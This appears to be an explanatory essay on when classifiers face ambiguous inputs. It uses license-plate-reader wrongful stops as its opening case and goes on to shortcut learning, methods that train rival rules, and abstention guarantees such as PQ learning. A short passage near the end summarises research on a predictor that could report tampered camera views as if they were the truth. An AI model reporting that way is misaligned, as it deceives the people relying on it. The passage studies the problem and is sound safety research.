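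The error began in Los Angeles, where the manufacturer lost a plate, 34 03 DTM, during a photo shoot and reported the loss. New Jersey, which issued the plate, prints the middle two digits of manufacturers' plates much smaller than the rest. The record left out those digits and listed the plate as 34 DTM. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM. An officer told him that cameras were tracking four other cars in Minnesota with the same plate pattern, and that the police believed his plates were stolen. So the record misidentified the missing plate, and the police had also come to treat a lost plate as stolen.

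A second motoring journalist, Tim Esterdahl, had a similar experience in Nebraska. He writes in *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026) that the officer "did exactly what he was supposed to do". He blames the plate reader for matching the wrong vehicle, and a police database that could not verify the identification number of a car owned by its manufacturer.

Flock's defence is that its software "correctly read what it was supposed to read", as a company spokesman named Thomas put it in a quote in Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*. The software was looking for the characters 34 DTM and found them. Thomas added that it would have reported a match even if the 10 had been full size, because police want alerts on partial matches, since a partial plate is sometimes all they have at first. Flock trains officers to compare the full plate with the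 entry before they act.

Partial matches can help police. A reader of Schneier's blog recalled seeing a pickup weave across a motorway in Utah about 30 years ago and giving the police its make and part of its plate number. He later saw the truck at the roadside, with its driver failing a sobriety test. A system that required complete plates would have been no help. But that search covered one stretch of road, and the police knew they had only part of the plate. The Los Angeles entry went out nationwide, with nothing to show that it was incomplete.

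Feder at first thought the software had missed the small digits. In a later interview with Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, published as The Drive's *Flock’s CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Feder accepted that the software had detected the 10 but had not been set to search for it. The Institute for Justice still lists both Range Rover stops as misreads. If Thomas is right that a full-size 10 would have made no difference, the rule for matching plates caused the error, and a more accurate reader would have sent the same alert.

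Langley said in that interview that Flock already abstains in some cases. If the plate reader assigns 99% confidence to four characters but only 80% to the fifth, the system stores the image and sends no alert. He did not reveal the threshold. He justified the rule by saying that Flock trains officers to check alerts but knows that "humans are going to make mistakes".

This safeguard tests the wrong probability for a case like Feder's. Suppose the reader gives each of the five large characters a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, "34 DTM" is about 95% likely to be correct. But the two missing digits could be anything from 00 to 99. If all 100 plates are in use and equally likely to pass the camera, the chance that a matching car carries the lost plate is 1%. For the decision to alert the police, p in Chow's rule should be the chance that this is the wanted car. That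 chance is at most 1% here, however clear the photograph is.

The data-processing inequality partly supports Flock. The software could not have repaired the entry "34 DTM", because nothing in it indicated which two digits were missing. But it could have compared the lengths and noted in the alert that the plate in the photograph had seven characters and the entry had five. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, objects that Flock's alerts do not separate full matches from partial ones. If the alerts were labelled, police who want partial matches would still get them, and officers would know which ones to double-check.

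Langley's own reasoning supports this objection. Flock withholds alerts based on doubtful readings because it doesn't trust every officer to check them. Alerts based on incomplete matches need the same check, so relying on the officer is no safer with those alerts.

The officers could also have noticed the mismatch, since one of them showed Feder a close-up in which the plate clearly read 34 10 DTM. After the stop, they ran the car's identification number, which came back clean. The agency that made the original entry, which was the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department according to The Drive, had the best chance of all to catch the error. Flock's defence rebuts the charge that it misread the plate and fairly places the first mistake elsewhere, but it does not justify sending an alert that gave no sign of a mismatch visible in the company's own photograph.

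The error was easier to spot than to correct, because Plymouth's police could not change the entry. It was in the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that other plate-reader companies also use. Flock lets a police department suppress alerts for a bad entry, but only for itself, so the next town's cameras could have flagged Feder again. Langley proposes letting any department challenge an entry, which would then be removed unless the department that made it objected within a day or a week. He would also like entries to expire unless someone renews them, which would remove old mistakes but also the entries for some cars that are still missing.

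Flock announced changes to its system in August 2026. The changes described in AP's *Flock makes changes amid backlash over license plate reader network* (2026) address officers' misuse of searches, outside access and how long the company keeps data, but not partial matches or outdated entries.

### Outdated records in Los Angeles

The Range Rover entry was wrong from the start, but a correct entry can also become wrong later, for example when police recover a stolen car and return it to its owner. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts from August and September 2025. Officers confirmed 161 as accurate plate matches but later found that the vehicles were not stolen.

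News coverage made more of this number than the review supports. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that police pulled over 161 innocent people, but the review counts alerts and does not report how many led to a stop. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gives an error rate of 32.3% for Flock cameras, but the alerts came from Axon cameras inside police cars. The percentage matches 161 divided by the sum of those 161 alerts and the 337 recoveries of stolen vehicles, and other denominators give very different results.

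| 161 alerts as a share of | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for cars not stolen, plus recoveries | 498 | 32.3% |
| Different plates that set off an alert | 5,911 | 2.7% |
| All in-car alerts, including duplicates | 50,183 | 0.3% |

None of these figures is a reliable error rate. Officers recorded no action for 4,575 of the alerts, so nobody knows how many of those cars were stolen. For another 1,182, the recorded action did not match what had happened. That leaves only 154 of the 5,911 plates, but 161 alerts were for cars that were not stolen, so the categories must overlap or count different things. The inspector general warns that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

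The cause of the 161 alerts is also uncertain. The review mentions late updates as one reason a plate can stay on a hot list, but does not say how many of the alerts they explain. The police department told 404 Media that such cases generally result from delays outside its control, for instance when another police force or a vehicle's owner is slow to clear a plate. That may be true of many. But the department's own staff work around the clock to enter and remove the vehicles it reports stolen, and nobody has published a breakdown of whose entries were out of date.

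Officers had confirmed all 161 plate matches in the review. Unless they confirmed some wrongly, a higher confidence threshold for reading characters could have prevented these alerts only by discarding correct readings.

A company's accuracy figures can also omit such cases. Flock says on its website that officers flag only nine in a million alerts as inaccurate, a figure that Security Management could not verify. Langley puts it below one in a million. If officers judge an alert by whether the camera read the plate correctly, as they did when they confirmed the matches in Los Angeles, they would count an alert about a car that its owner recovered last month as accurate.

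Outdated records are also hard for officers to notice. Los Angeles police must try to verify an alert before they stop a car, and the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *09-004 Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) System* requires desk staff to confirm a vehicle's current status after an alert from a fixed camera. This catches an entry deleted after the camera's copy of the list was made. If nobody has deleted the entry, the check returns the same wrong answer. The photograph doesn't help either, because the plate and the car both match. The owner and the police who recovered the car know the entry is outdated, so the remedy has to include a quick way for them to clear it.

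### When bad input is an excuse

"Garbage in, garbage out" is true only in the sense that no system can reliably give an answer that its inputs and prior knowledge do not determine. This excuses a system for failing to find the answer, but it excuses a wrong answer only if the people who built and ran the system could not have detected a problem even with reasonable effort.

By that standard, a camera company has a good excuse when it correctly reads the plate of a car that the police forgot to clear, though the police have no such excuse. The company's excuse is poor when its photograph shows two digits that are missing from the record. A classifier's makers also cannot call a clear picture garbage just because they never trained the classifier to read it.

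## Which data reveals the intended relationship

When a classifier misreads a clear picture, its makers can collect more training data, but only some kinds of data will help. Clean, correct and plentiful examples can still leave the answers for other inputs underdetermined, meaning that rules that fit the examples equally well disagree on those answers.

A vast number of rules can fit the same training examples. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that if a network is flexible enough to represent any rule, the training examples constrain its answers only on those examples. For 20 unfamiliar digits, that leaves 10^20 possible sets of answers, only one of which is completely right.

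### An American reader in Europe

Suppose a company trains a classifier to read house numbers using only American photographs, in which every 1 is a single vertical line and every 7 has a horizontal stroke across the top. The company then uses the classifier in Lyon. Many Europeans write a 1 with a long stroke slanting down to the left from the top, which makes it look like an American 7.

At least two rules fit all the American photographs. Under the "any-stroke" rule, a mark is a 7 if any stroke runs left from its top. Under the "level-stroke" rule, that stroke must be level, and a mark with a slanting stroke is a 1. A reader that has learned the any-stroke rule reads number 11 as 77, probably with high confidence, because each mark has the feature that separated 7s from 1s in training.

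More American photographs do not help, however many the company collects. By Bayes' rule, each new label changes the odds between the two rules as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(label, if any-stroke is right) ÷ P(label, if level-stroke is right).

Suppose the odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of the any-stroke rule, and people labelling the photographs confuse 1s and 7s 1% of the time. An American 7 has a 99% chance of being labelled "7" under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still 3 to 1 after ten million American photographs.

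Unlabelled photographs from Lyon contain many marks with a slanting upstroke. A detector could flag this shape as new, but the pictures alone do not show which digit it represents.

A few labels are enough to show which rule is intended. One correctly labelled European 1 gives a ratio of 0.01 ÷ 0.99, which makes the odds 33 to 1 in favour of the level-stroke rule. A second raises the odds to more than 3,000 to 1.

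Knowledge of how houses are numbered can replace the labels. Suppose the houses along one side of a street are 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 and 21. The any-stroke rule gives 9, 77, 73, 75, 77, 79 and 27, which is out of order and includes 77 twice. The level-stroke rule gives a rising sequence of odd numbers. The company needs only the camera's position for each photograph and the assumption that house numbers rise along a street. The frequency of each first digit is a weaker clue. On a street numbered from 1 to 50, eleven numbers begin with 1 and only one begins with 7, so a shape that begins a fifth of the numbers is probably a 1.

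Some marks would remain ambiguous. A hurried American 7 with a sloping top can look exactly like a European 1, and the reader then needs to know which country the photograph comes from, as with the oval in Cairo.

Handwritten digits in Swedish church records provide a real case of an unfamiliar style. The ARDIS collection contains 7,600 images of single digits from these records. According to *A Survey of Historical Document Image Datasets* (2022), the best classifier trained on other collections read only 58.8% of the digits correctly, while training on ARDIS itself gave 98.6%. That best classifier was a network trained on MNIST, which has about nine times as many images as ARDIS. A network trained on a US Postal Service collection read only 35.4% correctly. *Introducing a new high-resolution handwritten digits data set with writer characteristics* (2020) notes that the postal digits came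 from ZIP codes on mail at the main post office in Buffalo, New York.

*An End-to-End Approach for Recognition of Modern and Historical Handwritten Numeral Strings* (2020) attributes most of the errors to handwriting styles missing from the modern collections. However, the Swedish digits are also old and written in a gothic cursive that varies widely in size and slant, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the digits coming from another country. They do show that the digits were readable and that the larger collections lacked the examples needed to read them.

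### Equal test scores, different answers

In the Lyon example, the two rules are known in advance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines whether real training leaves such choices open. The researchers trained many classifiers with the same design and training data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on ordinary test data, and they use "stress tests" on other kinds of input to look for differences between them.

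They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
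| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Severe motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Severe change of contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Severe pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was also little help in predicting which copies would do best on pixelated ones, since the correlation between the two accuracies was too weak to distinguish from zero.

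Two ResNet-50 copies also gave different answers for 24.5% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. For BiT, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%.

However, most of the loss of accuracy was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 points, while the copies typically differed by two or three. Changing the seed reveals only the parts of the learned rule that depend on chance. If training produces the same wrong rule in every copy, the copies will give the same wrong answers.

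In the same study, researchers trained ten copies of a classifier that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of new-camera images could not easily explain the difference. Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth. A hospital that checked calibration only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to choose one over the other.

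Variation between copies also makes it harder to compare different designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulates medical-imaging tests to work out how much more evidence researchers need to claim that one model outperforms another once they account for this variation.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favours the wrong rule. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Because the ink conveyed some of the doctors' knowledge, ignoring it would have lowered the classifier's test score. In the Lyon example, by contrast, the company could switch to the intended rule without losing accuracy on American photographs.

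### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many of deep learning's problems as symptoms of shortcut learning, and suggests that both biological and artificial learners may be prone to it.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a collection of chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung had already received treatment, so their X-rays show a thin drain. A classifier can learn to look for the drain, which works well on similar X-rays but less well on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

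Researchers can study shortcuts more precisely by building one into the data. For *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made 50,000 training images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Every image in one class had a zero above a car, and every image in the other had a one above a truck. A classifier could therefore label every training image correctly from the digit, the vehicle, or both.

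To find out which part the networks used, Shah and colleagues randomized one half of each test image at a time. Performance fell to chance when they randomized the digits but did not change when they randomized the vehicles. All four types of network had learned to use only the digit, although the vehicles alone would have allowed 95.4% accuracy.

A network that ignores the vehicle is just as confident about a zero above a truck as about a zero above a car, so its confidence gives no warning. Averaging several networks did not help either, because they all relied on the digit.

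The effect also occurs with more than two classes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) paired each of the ten digits with a different kind of object and used the object as the label. The network again relied mainly on the digit.

### Training rules to disagree

If ordinary training keeps finding the same rule, engineers can train several different rules and then choose between them. Lee and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cows and camels. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, one rule can identify the animal by its appearance and another by the background. One labeled picture of a cow in a desert is enough to choose between them.

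Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training images and a set of unlabelled images from the new conditions. It trains one network with two or more separate final layers, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

penalty on labelled images + λ₁ × mutual information between the answers on unlabelled images + λ₂ × departure from the expected mix of answers.

The mutual information is zero when knowing one layer's answer gives no clue to the other's. If the unlabelled images contain all four combinations of digit and vehicle in equal numbers, a digit rule and a vehicle rule agree on half of them, and their answers are independent. Rewarding disagreement instead could produce a rule that still depends entirely on the digit but always gives the opposite answer to the digit rule on the unlabelled images. The last term in the sum prevents a layer from giving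 the same answer to every unlabelled image.

An engineer then sorts the unlabelled images by how strongly the layers disagree, has somebody label the top few, and keeps the layer that gets the most right. Labelling an image on which the layers agree, such as a zero above a car, wouldn't help the engineer choose between them.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a similar method called D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after the other. The first network learns in the ordinary way. The second has to fit the same labelled images, but it also incurs a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled ones. With two classes, A and B, the penalty for each unlabelled image is

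−log(p₁(A) × p₂(B) + p₁(B) × p₂(A)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. If the first network gives a European 1 a 0.9 probability of being a 7 and the second does the same, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it a 0.9 probability of being a 1, the penalty falls to 0.20.

Both methods helped on images that pair a digit with a vehicle. When the correct answer depended on the vehicle and the digits were random, ordinary training did no better than guessing. DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy, and one label was enough to pick the better layer. D-BAT reached 73.3%. On coloured digits, where each digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in the test, D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2%.

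Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on photographs of land birds and water birds. In the training photographs, the background always matched the bird. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each classifier handled worst. DivDis got 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of networks trained independently. With four labels from the new conditions, it did better than two methods that used 128 labels to adjust an ordinary network.

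Results on data without an artificial shortcut are mixed. For detecting tumours in images from a new hospital, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1%. For recognizing household and office objects in a new style of picture, it raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 51.1%, which is within the margin of error.

Besides a small number of labels, both methods need suitable unlabelled images. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the unlabelled images of cars and trucks with images of other subjects, such as frogs and cats, D-BAT's accuracy on the digit-and-vehicle test fell from 73.3% to 58.0%.

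Benoit and colleagues found that each method works best with a particular mix of unlabelled images. D-BAT penalizes agreement on every unlabelled image, so it does best when the digit and the vehicle always conflict. If half the unlabelled images show the same pairs as in training, D-BAT penalizes the vehicle rule on that half, where it correctly agrees with the digit rule. DivDis is designed to produce independent answers, so it does best with that even mix. With other mixtures, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. An engineer who doesn't yet know which feature is the shortcut can't easily check the mix.

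The choice of network also matters. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the second-best combination of design and earlier training was used instead of the best. Training more rules did not close the gap. On the bird photographs, D-BAT scored 57.1% with either two rules or five. Benoit and colleagues also prove that for n images with two possible answers, there can be 2n − 1 rules that all disagree with one another on at least half of the images, with no rule right on more than half. Training a varied set of rules therefore does not guarantee that the set includes a good one.

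The unlabelled photographs from Lyon would differ from the American ones in more than the shape of the 1. If many of the numbers were on blue enamel plates, the second network could learn to read only the blue plates differently. It would then disagree with the first network without having learned anything about upstrokes. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning a different feature.

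Engineers can sometimes choose between rules without labels from the new conditions. Lee and colleagues mapped the image regions that influenced each layer and found that one layer used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Anyone who knows that the vehicle matters can pick the right layer from one map. That would not work for the European 1, because both rules depend on the same stroke at the top of the digit.

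Labellers can also give reasons with their answers. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) found that models trained with these reasons agreed with one another more often and were less affected by misleading features deliberately added to the training data. For the American 7s, a useful reason would have to say that the stroke is level, because its position alone fits both rules.

### Inductive ambiguity identification

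All these methods require somebody to suspect an ambiguity and collect images that might reveal it. Some AI safety researchers have asked whether a system could find the ambiguity itself. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this problem inductive ambiguity identification. The aim is a system that detects when its training data leaves the answer to a new input largely undetermined, and consults a person only when necessary.

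A well-known parable illustrates how training data can fail to reveal the intended relationship. The US Army supposedly built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well, and researchers found that the Soviet tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the American ones all under cloud, so the network had learned to measure brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich described a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier identified insects on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, which varied with the day each slide was made.

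A system that solved the problem would detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks under cloud and request labels for them. Taylor and colleagues discuss several possible approaches. A Bayesian classifier could track its uncertainty about whether brightness matters, but only if its designers had given it a variable for brightness. An active learner keeps a set of plausible rules and requests labels for images that would eliminate some of them, such as an American tank in sunshine. A related approach answers only where all the plausible rules agree, which can provide formal guarantees under strong assumptions.

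Deciding which questions to ask is also difficult. Any set of photographs is ambiguous in countless ways, including the time of day, the make of camera and the colour of the ground. A system would be useless if it asked about all of them, and might never reach the question that matters if it asked in the wrong order. People find it obvious that the type of tank matters more than the weather, but the labels do not contain that information.

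MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk for a general audience, used inductive ambiguity identification as its detailed technical example. Much of the later work uses other names. DivDis and D-BAT carry out part of the programme by producing competing rules and finding the images on which those rules differ. They work with neural networks, which the methods with formal guarantees could not handle in 2016, but they are not guaranteed to find the ambiguity that matters.

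Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a harder version. They imagine a system that predicts what cameras will show, and people use its predictions to choose actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine while something terrible happened. Suppose people train the system to report what is really happening, using examples in which the cameras are accurate. Reporting the truth and reporting what the cameras show both fit these examples perfectly. Unlike a resident of Lyon, who can read the house numbers, a person who relies on the tampered cameras would give the wrong label, so more labels may not help.

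### Whether simplicity or broad training selects the right rule

Classifiers do learn, even though countless rules fit the American photographs. Some of these rules read every number correctly except on green doors, but training almost never produces them. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and simple rules are often the intended ones. Without some such tendency, no amount of data could determine how a network should read a new photograph.

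The tendency to learn simple rules leads networks to the wrong rule when a shortcut is simpler than the intended one. It caused the wrong choice in the experiments with digits and vehicles. Shah and colleagues found that networks can prefer a simple feature even when it fits the training data less well. In one of their artificial datasets, a simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy and more complicated ones could give 100%, but networks still relied only on the simple feature. In the Lyon example, the any-stroke rule is arguably the simpler of the two because it ignores the angle of the stroke.

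It is also not always clear which rule is simplest. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid ones. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, properly nested, as in "(())", or had unequal numbers. A network could therefore succeed by counting the brackets or by checking their order. All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order.

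One-layer networks never learned to check the order. Those with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on their settings and the random seed. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and so favours simpler rules, made counting more common in networks with one or three layers but made checking the order more common in those with two. A few one-layer networks classified the new strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They did not use this rule on familiar strings, so an ordinary test could not have revealed it.

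Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow by examining its internal calculations on familiar strings. This method might eventually reveal an ambiguity before any unfamiliar input arrives, but the researchers already knew the main candidate rules and what to look for.

The intended rule may also be complicated. In *implications of automated ontology identification*, an AI Alignment Forum discussion of problems like the one with the cameras, a participant notes that a strong simplicity requirement could exclude the honest rule, because that rule might have to translate the workings of a very large predictor. Another asks where the missing information would come from if a narrow set of examples were enough, and the suggested reply is that it comes from an assumption about the true rule. Any preference for simplicity relies on such an assumption and helps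 only as far as the assumption is correct.

Broad pretraining, in which a network first learns from a very large and varied dataset, is a better solution because it can supply the missing examples. A general vision-language model was probably trained on many European 1s in contexts that make their meaning clear. Class names can also help. If the labels are "cow" and "camel" instead of "class 0" and "class 1", a model that has learned those words from text can use their meanings to classify by the animal rather than the grass.

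The experiments by D'Amour and colleagues partly support this view. BiT, which had the broader training, was twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on objects in unusual settings, and its copies gave different predictions half as often. But accuracy on those objects and on two kinds of damaged image varied more between BiT copies than between ResNet-50 copies, even though the BiT copies all started from the same pretrained network.

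The researchers also trained BERT, an older language model, from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But their associations between professions and gender matched US employment figures to different degrees, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. Pretraining did not determine how much the models would rely on stereotypes, and the accuracy test could not show the difference.

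A company can use a small labelled sample to check whether pretraining has resolved a particular ambiguity. Suppose it labels 20 photographs from Lyon that each contain a 1 with an upstroke. A reader that follows the any-stroke rule will get nearly all of them wrong, so a reader that gets all 20 right almost certainly doesn't follow that rule. It may still not be accurate enough for a map. By the formula used earlier for setting a threshold, no errors in 20 photographs shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate on such photographs is below about 14%. Showing that it is below 2% would take about 150 photographs with no errors.

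## What can be guaranteed by declining where candidate rules disagree

Without labelled photographs from Lyon, the company cannot tell which rule its reader should follow there, but the reader can still avoid mistakes by declining marks on which the rules disagree. It would keep every rule that fits the training data, answer where all of them agree, and decline everywhere else. The any-stroke and level-stroke rules agree on an American 7 but disagree on a European 1, so the reader would answer the 7 and decline the 1.

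Suppose a classifier decides whether a mark is a 7 from the slope of its top stroke alone, and every candidate rule has the form "a 7 if the slope is between a and b degrees". In the training data, marks with slopes of −5, 0 and 10 degrees were 7s, and marks with slopes of −30 and 45 degrees were not. A rule that fits these examples must have its lower limit between −30 and −5 and its upper limit between 10 and 45. All such rules classify a mark at 4 degrees as a 7 and a mark at 60 degrees as something else. They disagree between −30 and −5 degrees and between 10 and 45 degrees, so the classifier declines to answer in those ranges.

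If the true rule is among the candidates, this classifier never gives a wrong answer. The true rule fits the training examples, so the classifier keeps it, and any answer that all the kept rules agree on must be correct. This holds wherever the new inputs come from, whereas the guarantee for a threshold on a confidence score holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the labelled sample.

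The drawback is that the classifier may decline almost everything. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 marks, none of them a 7. For any new slope, a rule that calls only a very narrow range of slopes around it a 7 fits the data, and so does a rule that puts the narrow range somewhere else. These rules disagree about the new mark, so the classifier has to decline every mark whose slope it has not seen. Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that this can happen even when the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

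### Learners that are never wrong

*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) describes a teacher who breaks a complicated rule into simple parts and teaches one part per lesson. A mistake in an early lesson could cause mistakes in every later lesson that builds on it, so it helps if the learner declines instead of guessing. Rivest and Sloan required a learner that makes no errors and seldom declines.

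That standard turned out to be too strict for some simple rules. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) reports that Jyrki Kivinen showed in 1990 that learning rectangles in this way can take an exponential number of examples. For example, if the true rule is a box that accepts half the range of each of 20 independent measurements, only about one input in a million satisfies it. Until one appears in training, a small box around any new input still fits the data, so the learner has to decline.

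Lihong Li, Michael Littman, Thomas Walsh and Alexander Strehl studied a related problem called "knows what it knows" learning. Inputs arrive one at a time, in any order, and the learner is told the right answer after it declines. With 100 candidate rules, one of them true, the learner declines at most 99 times, because each refusal eliminates at least one rule. Amin Sayedi and colleagues later studied how much allowing a few mistakes can reduce the number of refusals. With the same 100 rules, a learner that may make one mistake, and always sees the right answer afterwards, can give the answer most rules support whenever fewer than ten rules disagree, and decline otherwise. Each refusal then eliminates at least ten rules, and the mistake leaves at most nine, so the learner declines at most 17 times. Neither approach works for intervals on a line, because there are infinitely many and the inputs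 can keep landing in new places.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, returned to the case where new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. They showed that if the labels contain no errors, a learner can be right every time it answers, and studied how often it must decline to achieve this. When labels contain errors, a rule that fits them all may not exist. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore aimed to match the best available rule, and proved that a learner can do so by declining in a region that shrinks as the training data grow. Their exact method is too hard to compute in general, so they used an approximation.

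### PQ learning

Goldwasser and her colleagues combined abstention with new inputs from any source at all. Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q the distribution of the new ones. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q, and it has to produce a classifier for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of P that it declines + share of Q that it answers wrongly ≤ ε.

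They call this PQ learning. The second term counts wrong answers as a share of all new inputs, so it can be lower than selective risk. If a classifier answers 10% of the new inputs and its wrong answers make up 1% of all new inputs, the second term is 1% but the selective risk is 10%.

Some limit on refusals is necessary, because a classifier that declines everything never errs. The limit applies to familiar inputs because no fixed limit is possible for new ones. If the new inputs have nothing in common with the training examples, declining all of them may be the only safe choice.

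The earlier example with 1,000 training marks and no 7s shows why the learner needs the unlabelled inputs. The true range of slopes contains none of the training marks, so it lies in a single gap between two neighbouring ones. If the learner also has 1,000 unlabelled new marks, it can count how many fall in each gap, decline to classify those in any gap that contains more than 31, and call all the others "not a 7". Since the true range lies in one gap, the classifier gets at most 31 of the 1,000 new marks wrong, or 3.1%.

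The number of refusals is also limited, because the classifier declines only in gaps that contain more than 31 of the 1,000 new marks, and there can be at most 31 such gaps. Each gap usually covers only one or two in a thousand of the familiar marks, because none of the 1,000 training examples fell in it, so the classifier declines roughly 3% to 6% of familiar marks. If the limit were ten new marks per gap, the error rate would be at most 1%, but the classifier might have to decline in up to 90 gaps and refuse two or three times as many familiar marks.

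Without the unlabelled marks, the learner could not tell which gaps mattered. Any classifier that decides in advance what to decline is vulnerable to somebody who finds one input it gets wrong and sends it repeatedly. Similar inputs can also cluster without an attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019. Individual scans of COVID-19 patients might look normal, but a large cluster of similar new scans would be suspicious.

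This requirement is easier to meet for a map-maker, who can collect a month of photographs before classifying any of them, than for a system that has to answer immediately. Such a system can still run the check once a day and flag doubtful answers for inspection, but a penalty notice based on one of those answers may already have been sent.

### How Rejectron works

Listing every candidate rule is usually impossible. The team's algorithm, Rejectron, instead searches for one rival at a time:

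1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. Search for a rival rule c that gives the same answers as h on the training inputs but different answers on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. If c differs from h on more than a share ε of the new inputs, decline every input on which they differ. Then return to step 2, ignoring the new inputs already declined.
4. Otherwise, stop and use h to answer everything that remains.

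The search in step 2 can use an ordinary training program. With n training inputs and n new ones, the program receives each training input n + 1 times, labelled with h's answer, and each new input once, labelled with the opposite of h's answer. The best rival is the rule with the fewest errors on this artificial data. Contradicting h on a single training input adds n + 1 errors, while agreeing with h on all the new inputs adds only n. D-BAT trains a similar rival as an alternative rule, whereas Rejectron uses the rival to decide which inputs to decline.

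Suppose h has learned the any-stroke rule, ε is 2%, and a batch of 1,000 marks from Lyon includes 200 European 1s. The level-stroke rule fits all the American examples and contradicts h on those 200 marks. As long as more than 20 of them remain, the level-stroke rule exceeds the 2% limit on disagreement with h, so Rejectron must decline at least 180 before it can stop.

The general proof uses the same reasoning. The true rule is a possible rival because it fits the training data. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining new inputs, the true rule would differ from it wherever h was wrong, and the search would have continued. Errors on the sample of new inputs are therefore within the limit. Every rival agrees with h on the training examples, so Rejectron never declines one of them. A rule that declines none of many examples is unlikely to decline many others like them, so refusals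 on familiar inputs are rare. The procedure ends after at most 1/ε rounds, since each round removes more than a share ε of the new inputs.

Rejectron therefore ignores disagreements between two rules when they affect few of the new inputs. If it declined every input on which two rules disagree, it would decline everything when a narrow interval could surround any mark.

### How much data the guarantee needs

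The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the candidate rules are. A standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because an interval can include both, either or neither of two points, but with three points it cannot include the outer two and leave out the middle one.

For a class of rules with VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron declines at most a share ε* of familiar inputs and gives wrong answers to at most 2ε* of new ones, where

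ε* = √(8d × ln(2n) ÷ n) + 8 × ln(16/δ) ÷ n.

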